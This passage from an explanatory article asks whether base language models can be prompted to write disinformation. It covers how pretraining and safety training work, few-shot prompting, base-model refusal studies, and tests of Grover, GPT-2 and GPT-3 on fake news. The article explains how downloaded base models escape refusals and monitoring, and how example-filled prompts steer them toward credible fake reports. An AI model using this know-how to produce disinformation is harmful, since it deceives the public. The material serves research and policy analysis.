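# Can base models without safety training be prompted to write disinformation, and what does that say about the value of safety training?

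## What is a base model, and what does safety training add to it?

A base model is a large language model at the end of its first and longest stage of training, when it can continue a piece of text but does little else reliably. The chatbots most people use began as base models, which developers then trained further to carry out requests and to refuse some of them. Without this further training, a base model will usually continue a fabricated news story as smoothly as a real one. Several developers have put base models online for anyone to download for free, which complicates the argument that safety training protects the public from disinformation.

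### Predicting the next word

Developers make a base model by pretraining. They run an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, through a neural network that has to guess each next piece from the pieces before it. The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position the network gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure charges a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 for the right token costs about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, training minimises

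L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

by nudging the network's parameters, of which large models have hundreds of billions, in whatever direction brings L down. To produce text afterwards, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

L does not depend on whether the training text is true. A false sentence counts as much as a true one of the same length, and the penalty falls when the network's predictions match what people write in that kind of document. The network often assigns true statements a higher probability, because people repeat them more consistently than any particular error. But pretraining mostly teaches it how different kinds of documents are written. A wire report, for example, opens with a place name and soon quotes an official. Given an opening like that, the network will probably continue the report, whether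 or not the event took place.

### What post-training adds

Suppose someone types: "Write a short notice telling residents that the library will close early on Friday." A tuned model writes the notice, perhaps with a gap for the closing time. A base model continues the sentence as if it were part of a longer document. Sentences like this one tend to appear in worksheets, so a plausible continuation is "Use no more than 50 words and include a telephone number", followed by a second exercise. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this pattern in base models, which repeat the question, invent further questions, supply background, or answer in a way a person would not want. Some of the answers are very thin, or just "I don't know".

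The base model will probably still write a competent notice if the user types the heading and first line instead of a request for one. Pretraining gives the model the ability to write, but not a reliable tendency to do what a user requests. A few-shot prompt, which shows the model a handful of examples of the wanted text, can largely make up for this without any further training. Wang and colleagues wrote their paper to argue against some people's belief that base models' difficulty with instructions is a safeguard in itself.

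Instruction tuning makes the link permanent. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model further on them, typically with the same prediction penalty as before but far less text. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which people or another model pick the better of two answers and training makes answers like it more probable. Methods differ considerably between companies. For V4, a model family from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a two-step workflow that first optimised the separate networks inside each model and then improved how they work together. All training after the base stage is called post-training.

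Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or give weaker help with them, such as a general explanation instead of the finished product. It uses much the same methods as the rest of post-training, but for certain requests it rewards these responses. Wang and colleagues note that base models rarely refuse, because nobody has trained them to.

A refusal of this kind is learned behaviour, and the model keeps the ability to do what it refuses. A model that declines to write a fake news report can still write a real one, which takes the same prose skill. Refusing also depends on recognising a bad request from its wording, which is harder than it may seem, particularly for disinformation.

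### Disinformation is partly a matter of intent

The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation broadly, as false or misleading information "regardless of intent". Writers who distinguish misinformation from disinformation usually use the first for honest error and the second for false or misleading content that someone makes or spreads to deceive. For example, a person who invents a wrong date for a local election to keep neighbours from voting produces disinformation, while a resident who believes the date and passes it on spreads misinformation, even if their messages are identical.

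Text is disinformation because of the intent of the person who requested it, but the model has only the wording of the request to judge that intent by. There are few innocent reasons to ask for instructions to make a nerve agent, but many to ask for a newspaper article about a factory closing. The person asking could be a novelist, a teacher preparing a class on media literacy, or a propagandist. A model that refused all of them would be useless to the honest majority, so in practice safety training can catch only the requests whose wording reveals an intent to deceive.

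An influence operation is an organised, covert or deceptive effort to sway a target audience. It can involve more than false text, and can even use accurate statements. For example, if one office runs two hundred accounts that pose as unconnected citizens and post true but one-sided items, it deceives readers about who is speaking. Operators need accounts, some means of distribution and an audience, as well as something to post. Wei and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their survey between attacks that target the content and attacks that target the social setting around it, such as fabricated comments and fake engagement. A language model can help with both, but refusing to write an article directly limits only the content.

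### Refusals, monitoring and filtering

Arguments about "AI safeguards" often go wrong by confusing refusals with two other safeguards, monitoring users and filtering training text. The difference matters most when someone downloads a model.

A safety-trained model's refusals are in its parameters, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too. But the developer can no longer correct the downloaded copy's mistakes, and the new owner can alter it or choose a different model. Meta faced this problem in October 2026 when it released Muse Spark Open, a downloadable version of one of its own models. According to the company's description, quoted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training because people might run it without outside checks on its inputs and outputs. It also recommended that anyone deploying the model add checks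 suited to their own use. A firm building a customer-service bot may well do so, but a propagandist has no reason to.

Monitoring and account bans are part of the hosted service rather than the model itself. When a model is hosted, meaning that users can reach it only through the developer's own computers, the developer can log every request, look for patterns and close accounts. This can catch things that refusals miss. One article in the voice of a worried local parent isn't evidence of a campaign, but forty in a day from a single account, each in the voice of a different parent, suggest one. The developer can do none of this when users download the model and run it themselves, because their requests never leave their own machines.

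Many people run downloadable models on rented computers, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists Together AI, Groq and several other companies that serve the model to customers. Those companies could monitor use, but a user who disliked that could move the model to private hardware. Meta says two high-end Apple desktop computers can be enough.

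Developers can filter the pretraining text, removing certain documents before training so that the base model never learns from them. The effect carries over to every copy, base or tuned, downloaded or hosted, and undoing it would require training the missing knowledge back in. This makes filtering the most durable of these measures when the danger lies in a narrow body of technical knowledge. It looks close to useless against disinformation, because writing a false news story takes the same skill as writing a true one, and no developer is going to remove journalism from the training text. Removing known hoaxes would leave that skill intact. Outsiders also have little means of checking what a developer filtered. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full recipe for its data.

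When someone runs a model on their own machine, filtering remains in effect but does little to prevent disinformation, and the developer can't monitor how the model is used. The model keeps its trained refusals if the developer added them and the owner doesn't remove them, but a base model has none.

### Which base models people can download in late 2026

An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, which also include the training data and code, and from models such as Claude and GPT, which people can use only through the developer's interface. Being open-weight is separate from being a base model. Amazon, for example, lets customers of its Nova Forge service work with Nova models from the pre-trained stage as well as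 from later stages, so access to a base model can require an account.

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a leading developer that gives its base models away. Its V4 family appeared in April 2026, and in May DeepSeek's page on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, offered V4-Flash-Base and V4-Pro-Base next to the tuned V4-Flash and V4-Pro. The larger base model has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which Lambert classes among those that let people use, modify, sell and redistribute a model. The page showed about 11,400 downloads of V4-Pro-Base and 2.97 million of V4-Pro, which suggests that base models are inconvenient for ordinary purposes. Download counts are little guide to use by propagandists, though, because a campaign needs only one copy.

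Research groups also release base models. The American institute Ai2 has published base versions of its Olmo models, and EleutherAI's Pythia is a suite of base models for studying how models change with size. Older commercial base models remain in circulation because developers cannot recall files that thousands of people have already copied. Wang and colleagues ran their tests in 2024 on base versions of Meta's Llama 2, in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and on two Chinese families, Baichuan 2 and InternLM.

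The big Western releases of autumn 2026 look different, because what their makers announced was tuned models:

- Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, with the extra safety training and no mention of a base version. Its licence includes an acceptable-use policy, though Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.
- Reflection AI, an American company, followed a day later with Beam, which Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, describes as trained to finish tasks with less text.
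- The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 the same month, with three reasoning modes.
- Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo on 1 December as an "agentic reasoning model", meaning one for long tasks with many steps.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 also came only in tuned form. A developer can post base weights without a launch announcement, so Beam, Mistral Large 4 or Ergo may have a base version that this list misses. Still, the list suggests that commercial interest lies in tuned models, because buyers want models that follow instructions. The base model is a by-product that some companies release and others keep.

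Downloadable models are also not much weaker than hosted ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December.

Anyone with the hardware, or the money to rent it, can therefore run a large, recent model that no one has trained to refuse. Developers of hosted models still train theirs to refuse. Whether this is worthwhile depends on marginal risk, which is the harm a tool adds beyond what people could already do without it. People who want to deceive the public already have text editors, hired writers and DeepSeek's base models. If a base model will write falsehoods, what does training another model to refuse achieve?

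## How does a model that only continues text come to write fake news?

A base model writes a false news story the same way it writes a true one, by repeatedly adding a likely next token to the text it is given. The prompt needs to look like the start of a news report, but it doesn't need to tell the model to deceive. The most reliable way to write such a prompt is to include a few complete news reports.

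### From a headline to a story

Given the invented headline "Duck back on pond", the network probably gives "The" and "A" a high probability, because short news items often begin with them. If the program picks "The", words for ducks become likely. A few dozen steps later the text may reach an opening quotation mark. In a local news item, that mark is usually followed by something a resident would say, then a closing mark, "said" and a name. No resident has spoken, but the network still has to spread a total probability of 1 over the possible next tokens, and most of it goes to words that would fit.

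The probability of the whole story is the product of these steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

None of the factors depends on whether the duck exists. Each invented detail also becomes part of the text from which the model predicts later tokens. If the duck comes home on Tuesday in the second sentence, the day will probably still be Tuesday in the fourth, so the invented story is consistent much as a reported one would be.

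Choosing careful training text may not stop a base model from writing falsehoods, even though such text is mostly true. In *Position*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) make this argument about reasoning. A good textbook sometimes prints a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a base model given a question in the textbook's format may produce a wrong answer and then explain why it is wrong. This would be a perfectly good prediction of the textbook. They found passages like this in the training text of Ai2's OLMo, including one on a common mistake about supply and demand. In their view, correct output is only a by-product of pretraining. The point seems even stronger for news, because a hoax, unlike a textbook, doesn't label its errors.

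Whether a headline is true still has an indirect effect on what the model writes. Base models hold a great deal of factual knowledge, which affects what kind of document they predict will follow a headline. "Moon to close for repairs" is much more likely to open a satirical article than a wire report, so a large base model would probably continue it as satire. But a false headline that a newspaper might really have printed wouldn't steer the model away from writing a news report, and propagandists mostly want headlines of that sort.

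### Examples narrow down the kind of document

A headline alone could be followed by many kinds of text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, often treated the first sentence of a news article as a tweet and continued it with replies and follow-up tweets. It reliably produced short news articles when the prompt contained three earlier articles followed by the new title and subtitle. This technique is called few-shot prompting, and it doesn't require any instruction in the prompt.

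Here is a harmless case, with three notices from a village that doesn't exist and the headline of a fourth:

> **Bench repainted.** The bench by Little Ambling pond is green again. "It took two tins," said Mrs Orla Pettifer of the Green Committee. Please do not sit on it before Thursday.
>
> **Glove found.** A brown left-hand glove has turned up behind the piano in the hall. "It had been there some time," said Tom Aldous, caretaker. Please collect it before the jumble sale.
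>
> **Jam table moved.** The jam table will stand by the door this month. "People were queuing through the badminton," said Mrs Pettifer. Please bring your own bag.
>
> **Duck back on pond.**

A plausible continuation would be:

> The white duck that left Little Ambling pond on Sunday came home on Tuesday evening. "She walked up the lane as if nothing had happened," said Mr Aldous. Please do not give her bread.

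The best-known explanation of why this works comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. "In-context learning" is the general name for a model picking up a task from examples in its prompt, and *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of the subject, credits them with the first Bayesian reading of it. They start from the fact that documents are coherent. A biography remains a biography for pages, so a network can predict its later sentences better by inferring from the earlier ones what kind of document it is. They call the hidden kind a "concept" and write

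p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The probability of an output is a weighted average of its probabilities in each kind of document, where the weights are how probable each kind is given the prompt. The examples in the prompt mostly change the weights. With enough notices, nearly all the weight goes to "village newsletter", and the prediction is almost exactly what a village newsletter would contain.

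Bayes' rule says how fast the weights move. In the form that Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use, with c for the concept, c′ for everything else and x for the prompt:

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first bracket is the prior odds, before any examples. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the prompt is under the concept than under the alternatives. Suppose 1% of the documents the prompt could come from are village newsletters, and each notice is 20 times as probable in a village newsletter as elsewhere. The prior odds are then 1 to 99, and each notice multiplies the odds by 20.

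| Notices in the prompt | Odds for "village newsletter" | Probability | Probability if later notices count for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 20 to 99 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 400 to 99 | 80% | 57% |
| 3 | 8,000 to 99 | 99% | 87% |

Suppose also that newsletter notices quote a villager 90% of the time and other documents do so 10% of the time. With no notices in the prompt, the chance that the continuation quotes a villager is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 11%. With three, it is about 89%, even though the prompt never asks for a quotation.

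The last column of the table allows for diminishing returns, because real models seem to gain less from each further example. Bigelow and colleagues gave tuned models, mainly an 8-billion-parameter Llama, up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fitted a particular personality. The probability of a matching answer rose slowly, then suddenly, and then levelled off, as the Bayesian formula predicts. But the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grew in proportion to N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples, rather than to N. The column uses an α of 0.3, chosen only for illustration, and reaching 99% then takes five notices rather than three. The value of α may well be different for base models and for news items, which carry far more information than a yes or no.

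Xie and colleagues proved their result for artificial training text generated by hidden Markov models, simple random processes where an unseen state governs each next word. They showed that predictions become as good as possible as examples accumulate, provided that each example gives more information about the concept than the prompt's unusual format obscures. The format is unusual because, for instance, a real biography goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, while a prompt that teaches nationalities goes from a name to a nationality and then to another name. They also trained small networks on such text. Accuracy improved with more and longer examples, and the ability to learn from examples in the prompt depended on the training text having hidden concepts to infer.

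News is an easy case by this standard. Newsletters print one notice after another, so the Little Ambling prompt looks much like an ordinary newsletter page.

Researchers dispute whether large models literally follow Bayes' rule. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes work from the same year which found that language models violate the martingale property. Roughly, this property requires your current forecast to equal the average of the forecasts you would make after seeing the next few notices, taken over all the ways they could turn out. A system that violates it isn't doing exact Bayesian inference on interchangeable examples. Xie and colleagues' own small networks also gave different answers when the examples were reordered, which wouldn't happen under that kind of inference. The 99% figure therefore illustrates the mechanism and isn't a measurement. But the explanation of fake news depends only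 on the weaker claim that a few examples quickly shift probability towards one kind of document, which critics of the Bayesian account don't deny.

### What the model copies, and why it looks credible

The duck notice has the same layout as the other three: a headline, a fact, a quotation and a line beginning "Please". Its tone is similarly mild and slightly fussy. Like the others, it names one villager as its source, reusing Mr Aldous from the glove story. The model made up the day of the duck's return and the words in the quotation.

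Researchers have identified part of the mechanism behind the more literal copying. Chan and colleagues describe an "induction head", a small circuit that raises the probability of B when A has just appeared and was followed by B earlier in the text. Circuits like this could account for the recurring "Please". They are a less obvious explanation for tone, which doesn't require any particular word to recur. The idea that the model infers the kind of document explains more of that.

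Sourcing habits matter most for disinformation. In an honest newsletter, a quotation from the caretaker means that someone spoke to the caretaker. Readers seldom check, but they reasonably treat names, job titles and exact days as signs of reporting, because in most of what they read, such details come from reporting. A base model produces the same details without the reporting. If the examples are agency reports, the continuation will probably have a place name at the top, an unnamed official and a cautious "according to", and it may say that someone declined to comment when nobody had asked them.

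The model also picks up slant from the examples in its prompt. If every example covers a dispute between a landlord and a tenant but quotes only the landlord, the next story will probably do the same. This can happen without any instruction to be unfair, and each sentence might look reasonable by itself.

A human forger could do all of this too, and can invent a caretaker in a few seconds. The model can do it in whatever style the examples set, as many times as someone runs it. Because the program draws tokens at random, a second run on the same headline gives a different story, with a different quotation and possibly other changed details.

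### Where the text goes wrong

A few-shot prompt doesn't make a base model write reliably. The first problem with the duck notice is that the model keeps writing after the notice is finished. Newsletters contain many notices, so the model will probably continue with a fifth headline and then a sixth, on subjects nobody chose, until the program cuts the text off. Or it may turn the notice into a school exercise by adding "1. Why did the duck leave the pond?" Wang and colleagues describe this tendency to add questions.

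Drift happens because the model's own output is also evidence about what kind of text it is continuing. If the model happens to generate a sentence in which Mr Aldous describes the duck's "quest", a children's story becomes more likely, the next sentence reads a bit more like one, and the duck may be talking within a paragraph.

Repetition also makes further repetition more likely. Once a sentence has appeared twice, it is more likely to appear a third time, and induction heads probably contribute to this. Programs that always choose the most probable token are especially prone to such loops. This is one reason to choose tokens at random, but random choices cause more of the accidents that start drift.

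These problems get worse with length. Over longer passages, GPT-3 sometimes repeated itself, contradicted itself or wrote a sentence unrelated to the one before. If each sentence has a 2% chance of containing such an error, independently of the others, then a ten-sentence notice has no errors about 82% of the time and a fifty-sentence feature about 36% of the time. The 2% is invented, and the large base models of 2026 should do better than GPT-3 did, but at any fixed error rate short items are more likely to be free of errors than long ones.

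Factual errors cause a different problem. The model can invent any caretaker for a made-up village, but a false story about a real town has to match what its readers already know. The model may name a mayor who left office years ago or put the station on the wrong side of the river, so someone using it to write disinformation still has to check the facts.

Anyone who wants publishable text from a base model therefore has to generate several versions, discard some or most of them, and edit the rest. People selected and edited outputs this way when researchers at Georgetown University tested GPT-3 on disinformation. The usable-output rate is the share of outputs that a person can use after at most a light edit, and it largely determines whether the model saves a propagandist any work.

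### Some base models refuse

Several base models refuse harmful requests even though nobody has trained them to. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models: Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and the first LLaMA (7 billion). They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

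The prompts matter because the researchers wrote each request as a user's turn in a conversation and left the reply to an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that post-training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same idea, describes the Assistant before post-training as "pure roleplay". On this view, a base model refuses when it predicts that the assistant in the conversation would refuse, which is likely because polite assistants often decline to help with crimes. One reader of the LessWrong post remarked that a model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman".

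A further test in the comments supports this. Pythia, whose training text is public and largely predates chatbots, refused 13% of the harmful requests under a bare conversational layout. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite artificial intelligence assistant. Many of these refusals were what the researchers call incompetent refusals, in which the model writes that it doesn't understand or doesn't know how. The first LLaMA also gave many of these, so the 48% includes both replies that resemble moral refusals and replies that only express confusion or inability.

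Other tests give different numbers. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that the base version of OLMo refused few of 60 harmful prompts, while every later version refused nearly all of them. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured harmful answers instead of refusals. They rated 68.6% of base Llama 2's answers and 85.4% of base Gemma's as harmful, against 0% and 2.1% for the tuned versions. Base models evidently refuse some of the time, but much less than their tuned versions, and the rate varies a lot with the model, the prompt and the scoring.

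The first LLaMA refused about half of the harmful requests, although it was trained on text collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so ChatGPT's answers can't explain its refusals. They could explain refusals by later base models, because people have since posted ChatGPT's answers, including refusals, all over the web. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out training on other models' outputs for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively "clean".

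*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) adds a second reason for doubt by counting phrases in the training text. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, the collection used to train Pythia. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a close stand-in for OLMo's pretraining text, and 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the examples Ai2 used for instruction tuning. The OLMo base model began describing itself in the first person as an AI fairly early in its four trillion tokens of pretraining, but the frequency hardly increased after that. Of 765 such descriptions, 74% came when the prompt was a story about a chatbot, so the base model had learned to write about chatbots but seldom wrote as one.

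Šekrst studied small models (up to 1.4 billion parameters) and measured how they describe themselves, not whether they refuse. Still, the counts make it less likely that stray transcripts explain everything. One of the researchers behind the LessWrong post came to favour a more mundane explanation, that people online very often write things like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to".

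For some models, this was probably deliberate. Readers of the post pointed to the technical report for Qwen2, the successor to one of the tested models. It says that the developers used earlier Qwen models to write pretraining text and mixed in instruction data. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of their pretraining data. Both companies still call the result a base model.

Other researchers have pushed this much further:

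- In *It's All Training* (2026), they wrote instruction-following directly into a synthetic pretraining text. The resulting small model could answer multiple-choice questions straight away, while two similar models that learned from web text and PDFs gave no valid answers until they had post-training.
- *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes how its researchers turned harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant declines and explains why, with disinformation among the topics.
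- For *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), researchers added reflections on safety to the pretraining text and then attacked the base models before any further training. The attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time on the ordinary model, and 2.92% and 1.01% on two versions with the reflections.
- Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text of models with 6.9 billion parameters, and their scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 45% to 9%.

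So a model labeled "base" on a download page may no longer have trained only on ordinary human writing. This may matter less for fake news. A refusal is a likely continuation when the text so far is a conversation in which someone has just asked for something bad. The Little Ambling newsletter has no assistant and no request, and village newsletters almost never contain refusals.

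## What did tests of base models find?

In 2019, researchers began testing whether language models could write fake news. Developers did not yet routinely train models to refuse, so nearly all the early tests used base models. By mid-2021, researchers had found that a base model could write short news items that readers could barely tell from human ones, and that short political messages from GPT-3 could change some people's survey answers. But people usually picked out the best output before anyone judged it, and the researchers seldom recorded how much was discarded.

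### Grover, a model trained on news

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built a model called Grover to find out what a propagandist could do with a language model. Like any base model, Grover was trained only to predict text, but its training data was all news, 120 gigabytes from the 5,000 sites that Google News indexed. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and cost about $25,000 to train, plus another $10,000 to collect the data.

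Grover doesn't need examples in its prompt. The researchers split each training article into five fields and trained the model on their joint probability,

p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

where the domain is the address of the website. A user fills in some fields and the model writes the others. Given a website, a date and a headline, Grover writes the article, then a byline, and can then replace the headline with one that suits the article better. The domain does much the same job as the three notices from Little Ambling, because it narrows down the kind of document.

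The researchers took 100 articles from each of four groups: real news, Grover's imitations of it, articles from known propaganda sites, and Grover's versions of those. Three crowd workers, who are paid small sums for online tasks, rated each article from 1 to 3. Grover's propaganda scored 2.42 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the human-written propaganda. However, its imitations of real news scored lower than the real articles.

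The paper describes people as "easily fooled" by Grover's propaganda, which seems too strong. The trust question was "Does the article read like it comes from a trustworthy source?", which is mostly about style. Grover had learned its style from thousands of ordinary news sites, so it may just have tidied up badly written propaganda. Its articles also matched their headlines slightly less well than the human ones did (2.64 against 2.85). In *Show, Write, and Retrieve* (2021), a study of a later news generator, crowd workers asked to tell human articles from machine ones were right 76.4% of the time with Grover.

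Zellers and colleagues wanted to publish Grover because they thought the best defence against a generator was the generator itself. A detector built from Grover correctly classified 92% of articles as human or machine-written, against 73% for the best alternative. But it needed 5,000 of Grover's articles for training, and defenders wouldn't have that many labelled examples from a new propaganda site. With at most a few hundred, accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller version of Grover to the training data raised it to about 78%. This is a reasonable argument for giving defenders access to generators, but it assumes that the propagandist uses a related model.

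### GPT-2 and the nine-month release

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-2, a general-purpose base model that it announced in February 2019. It released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, immediately and held back the larger ones for fear of fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. GPT-2 had no safety training, so OpenAI could limit misuse only by restricting access to the model.

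Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain why OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model. The company had watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, but few explicit plans and no clear cases of people sharing malicious code. Most of these people didn't understand the technology well, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Students had also built and published a similar model, so withholding GPT-2 offered less and less protection. But the lack of visible misuse was mostly evidence about amateurs, because public forums reveal little about state propaganda agencies, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

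Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's stories. They gave it the opening of a *New York Times* report about the seizure of a North Korean ship, generated 20 continuations with each of the three largest versions, and kept the best three or four. About 500 people took part for each version, and each read one story. Around 66% of readers found the 355-million version's stories credible, compared with about 75% for the two larger versions and for the original report.

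The methodological appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) gives three reasons for discarding a story: bad grammar, factual errors and wandering off the subject, as when one account of the ship turned into a paragraph about Easter cake. The filter wasn't strict. One story that readers saw contained the statement that "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, is the initials of Kim Jong Un's father, which the appendix itself gives as an example of a factual error. Most readers of stories by the smallest version of GPT-2 still called them credible, which may have more to do with how people read than with how well GPT-2 wrote.

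The experiment has other weaknesses. All the stories were about the same ship, and each began with one or two genuine sentences from the *Times*, which probably made the rest more credible. With about 100 readers per story, a figure of 75% has a margin of error of eight or nine points either way, so the machine stories could have been noticeably less credible than the original without the test showing it.

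In a follow-up, Kreps and McCain replaced the hand selection with a script that removed common faults. Some participants noticed inaccuracies but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. The largest version beat the next largest mainly in its best stories, not its average ones, which would help a propagandist who generates many stories and publishes a few. Readers can believe a story without changing their minds, though. When Kreps, McCain and Brundage used GPT-2 to write about immigration, none of the stories changed readers' attitudes to it.

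Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it picked up each ideology fairly quickly. For *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), the centre tested GPT-3 with prompts adapted from extremist narratives. Prompting could now achieve some of what had required further training a year before.

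### Could readers recognise GPT-3's news stories?

OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3's news writing in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), using the three-article prompts described above. They had four models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, generate stories of about 200 words, and asked people whether a human or a machine had written each one. People were right 76% of the time with the smallest model. With the largest, usually called GPT-3, they were right 52% of the time, according to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of the research.

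Guessing would score 50%, so these percentages make readers look better than they were. Suppose a reader recognises a share k of the stories and tosses a coin for the rest. The expected score is

k + (1 − k)/2

A score of 76% then means recognising 52% of the stories, and a score of 52% means recognising only 4%.

People might get better at spotting machine text with practice. Solaiman and colleagues describe an experiment from the GPT-2 period in which crowd workers did no better than chance, while university students who had gone through some examples together did much better. But *Language Model Behavior* cites a 2021 experiment in which people given special instructions and examples reached only about 55% accuracy. Length probably matters more than practice. Readers spot machine text more easily in longer passages, and 200 words is a short article.

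The GPT-3 test measured whether the stories looked human-written, not whether readers believed them. OpenAI's researchers also did not ask the model to support a chosen falsehood. Its factual errors were accidental, and they could reveal that a model had written the story. A propagandist needs text that pushes a particular message, and researchers at Georgetown University directly tested whether a model could write it.

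### The Georgetown study

Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova published *Truth, Lies, and Automation* in May 2021 through Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They spent about six months working with GPT-3, which OpenAI then offered only to approved users. They studied what they call a human-machine team, in which a person writes the prompt, reads the output and keeps or edits the best of it. They divided the writing in a disinformation campaign into six tasks.

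GPT-3 did best at "narrative reiteration", or producing many short messages on one theme. The researchers gave it a set of tweets denying climate change and had it write more. In their own judgment, it "excels with little human involvement". Short messages leave little room to drift off topic, and a campaign can use dozens of slightly different versions of one opinion. Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021) describes a milder demonstration, in which the researchers entered five tweets from CSET's own account and GPT-3 produced more in the same style.

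Results were mixed on "narrative elaboration", which means writing a whole article from a headline. An interview with Lohn on CSET's website describes the test. The researchers supplied headlines from the *New York Times*, the *Epoch Times* and the Chinese state tabloid *Global Times*, then used a classifier they had built to check whether each article matched the outlet's style. GPT-3's *New York Times* articles matched only 52% of the time. If the classifier's options were the three outlets, guessing would have given about 33%. The researchers got much better results from GPT-2, an older and far smaller model, after about half an hour of further training on news articles.

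This kind of classifier measures style and can't show whether readers would believe the article. A fake story that reads more like a regional paper than the *New York Times* might still convince them. The test did show that extreme headlines controlled the output better than neutral ones. This fits the explanation that a prompt is evidence about the kind of document, since fewer publications would print an extreme headline.

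GPT-3 usually had trouble with longer articles. In one about a 2020 protest near the White House, it called the president a mayor. The researchers corrected mistakes like this and passed the article around their office, where most colleagues found it hard to tell whether a person had written it. Because they read the edited version, this result partly reflects the researchers' corrections.

In "narrative manipulation", GPT-3 had to rewrite an existing news story with a chosen slant. Infosecurity Magazine (2021) reports that the researchers used five Associated Press articles and asked for versions strongly for or against the subject. The rewrites scored lower for authenticity than the originals. CSET judged that GPT-3 did "reasonably well" but warned that the study was small. Lohn's interviewer thought that GPT-3 had often written a new and rather vague story on a similar theme instead of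 reworking the original. This would make GPT-3 less useful to a propagandist who wanted to keep the facts and change only the emphasis.

"Narrative seeding" means inventing material that could start a conspiracy theory. The prompt described the kind of message in one sentence. According to AlterNet's *This computerized program can produce QAnon-like 'conspiracy theories'* (2021), it then gave six posts by the anonymous figure behind QAnon, an American conspiracy movement. GPT-3 copied the style easily. The original posts are mostly cryptic questions and hints, so vagueness that would spoil a news report did no harm. According to Vice, the researchers didn't test the results on the public, for ethical reasons, so nobody knows whether believers would have accepted them.

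"Narrative wedging" messages target a particular group, often by race or religion, to provoke its members or set them against others. With a person shaping the prompts and reviewing the output, the team could within minutes produce messages it considered credible. GPT-3's messages used stereotypes and racist language. CSET's summary includes no reader ratings for this task.

### The survey on sanctions

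The last task was persuasion, which the researchers tested by surveying the public. They had GPT-3 write short arguments for and against withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China, and chose which ones to use. After respondents read five of the messages against sanctions, the share who opposed sanctions doubled.

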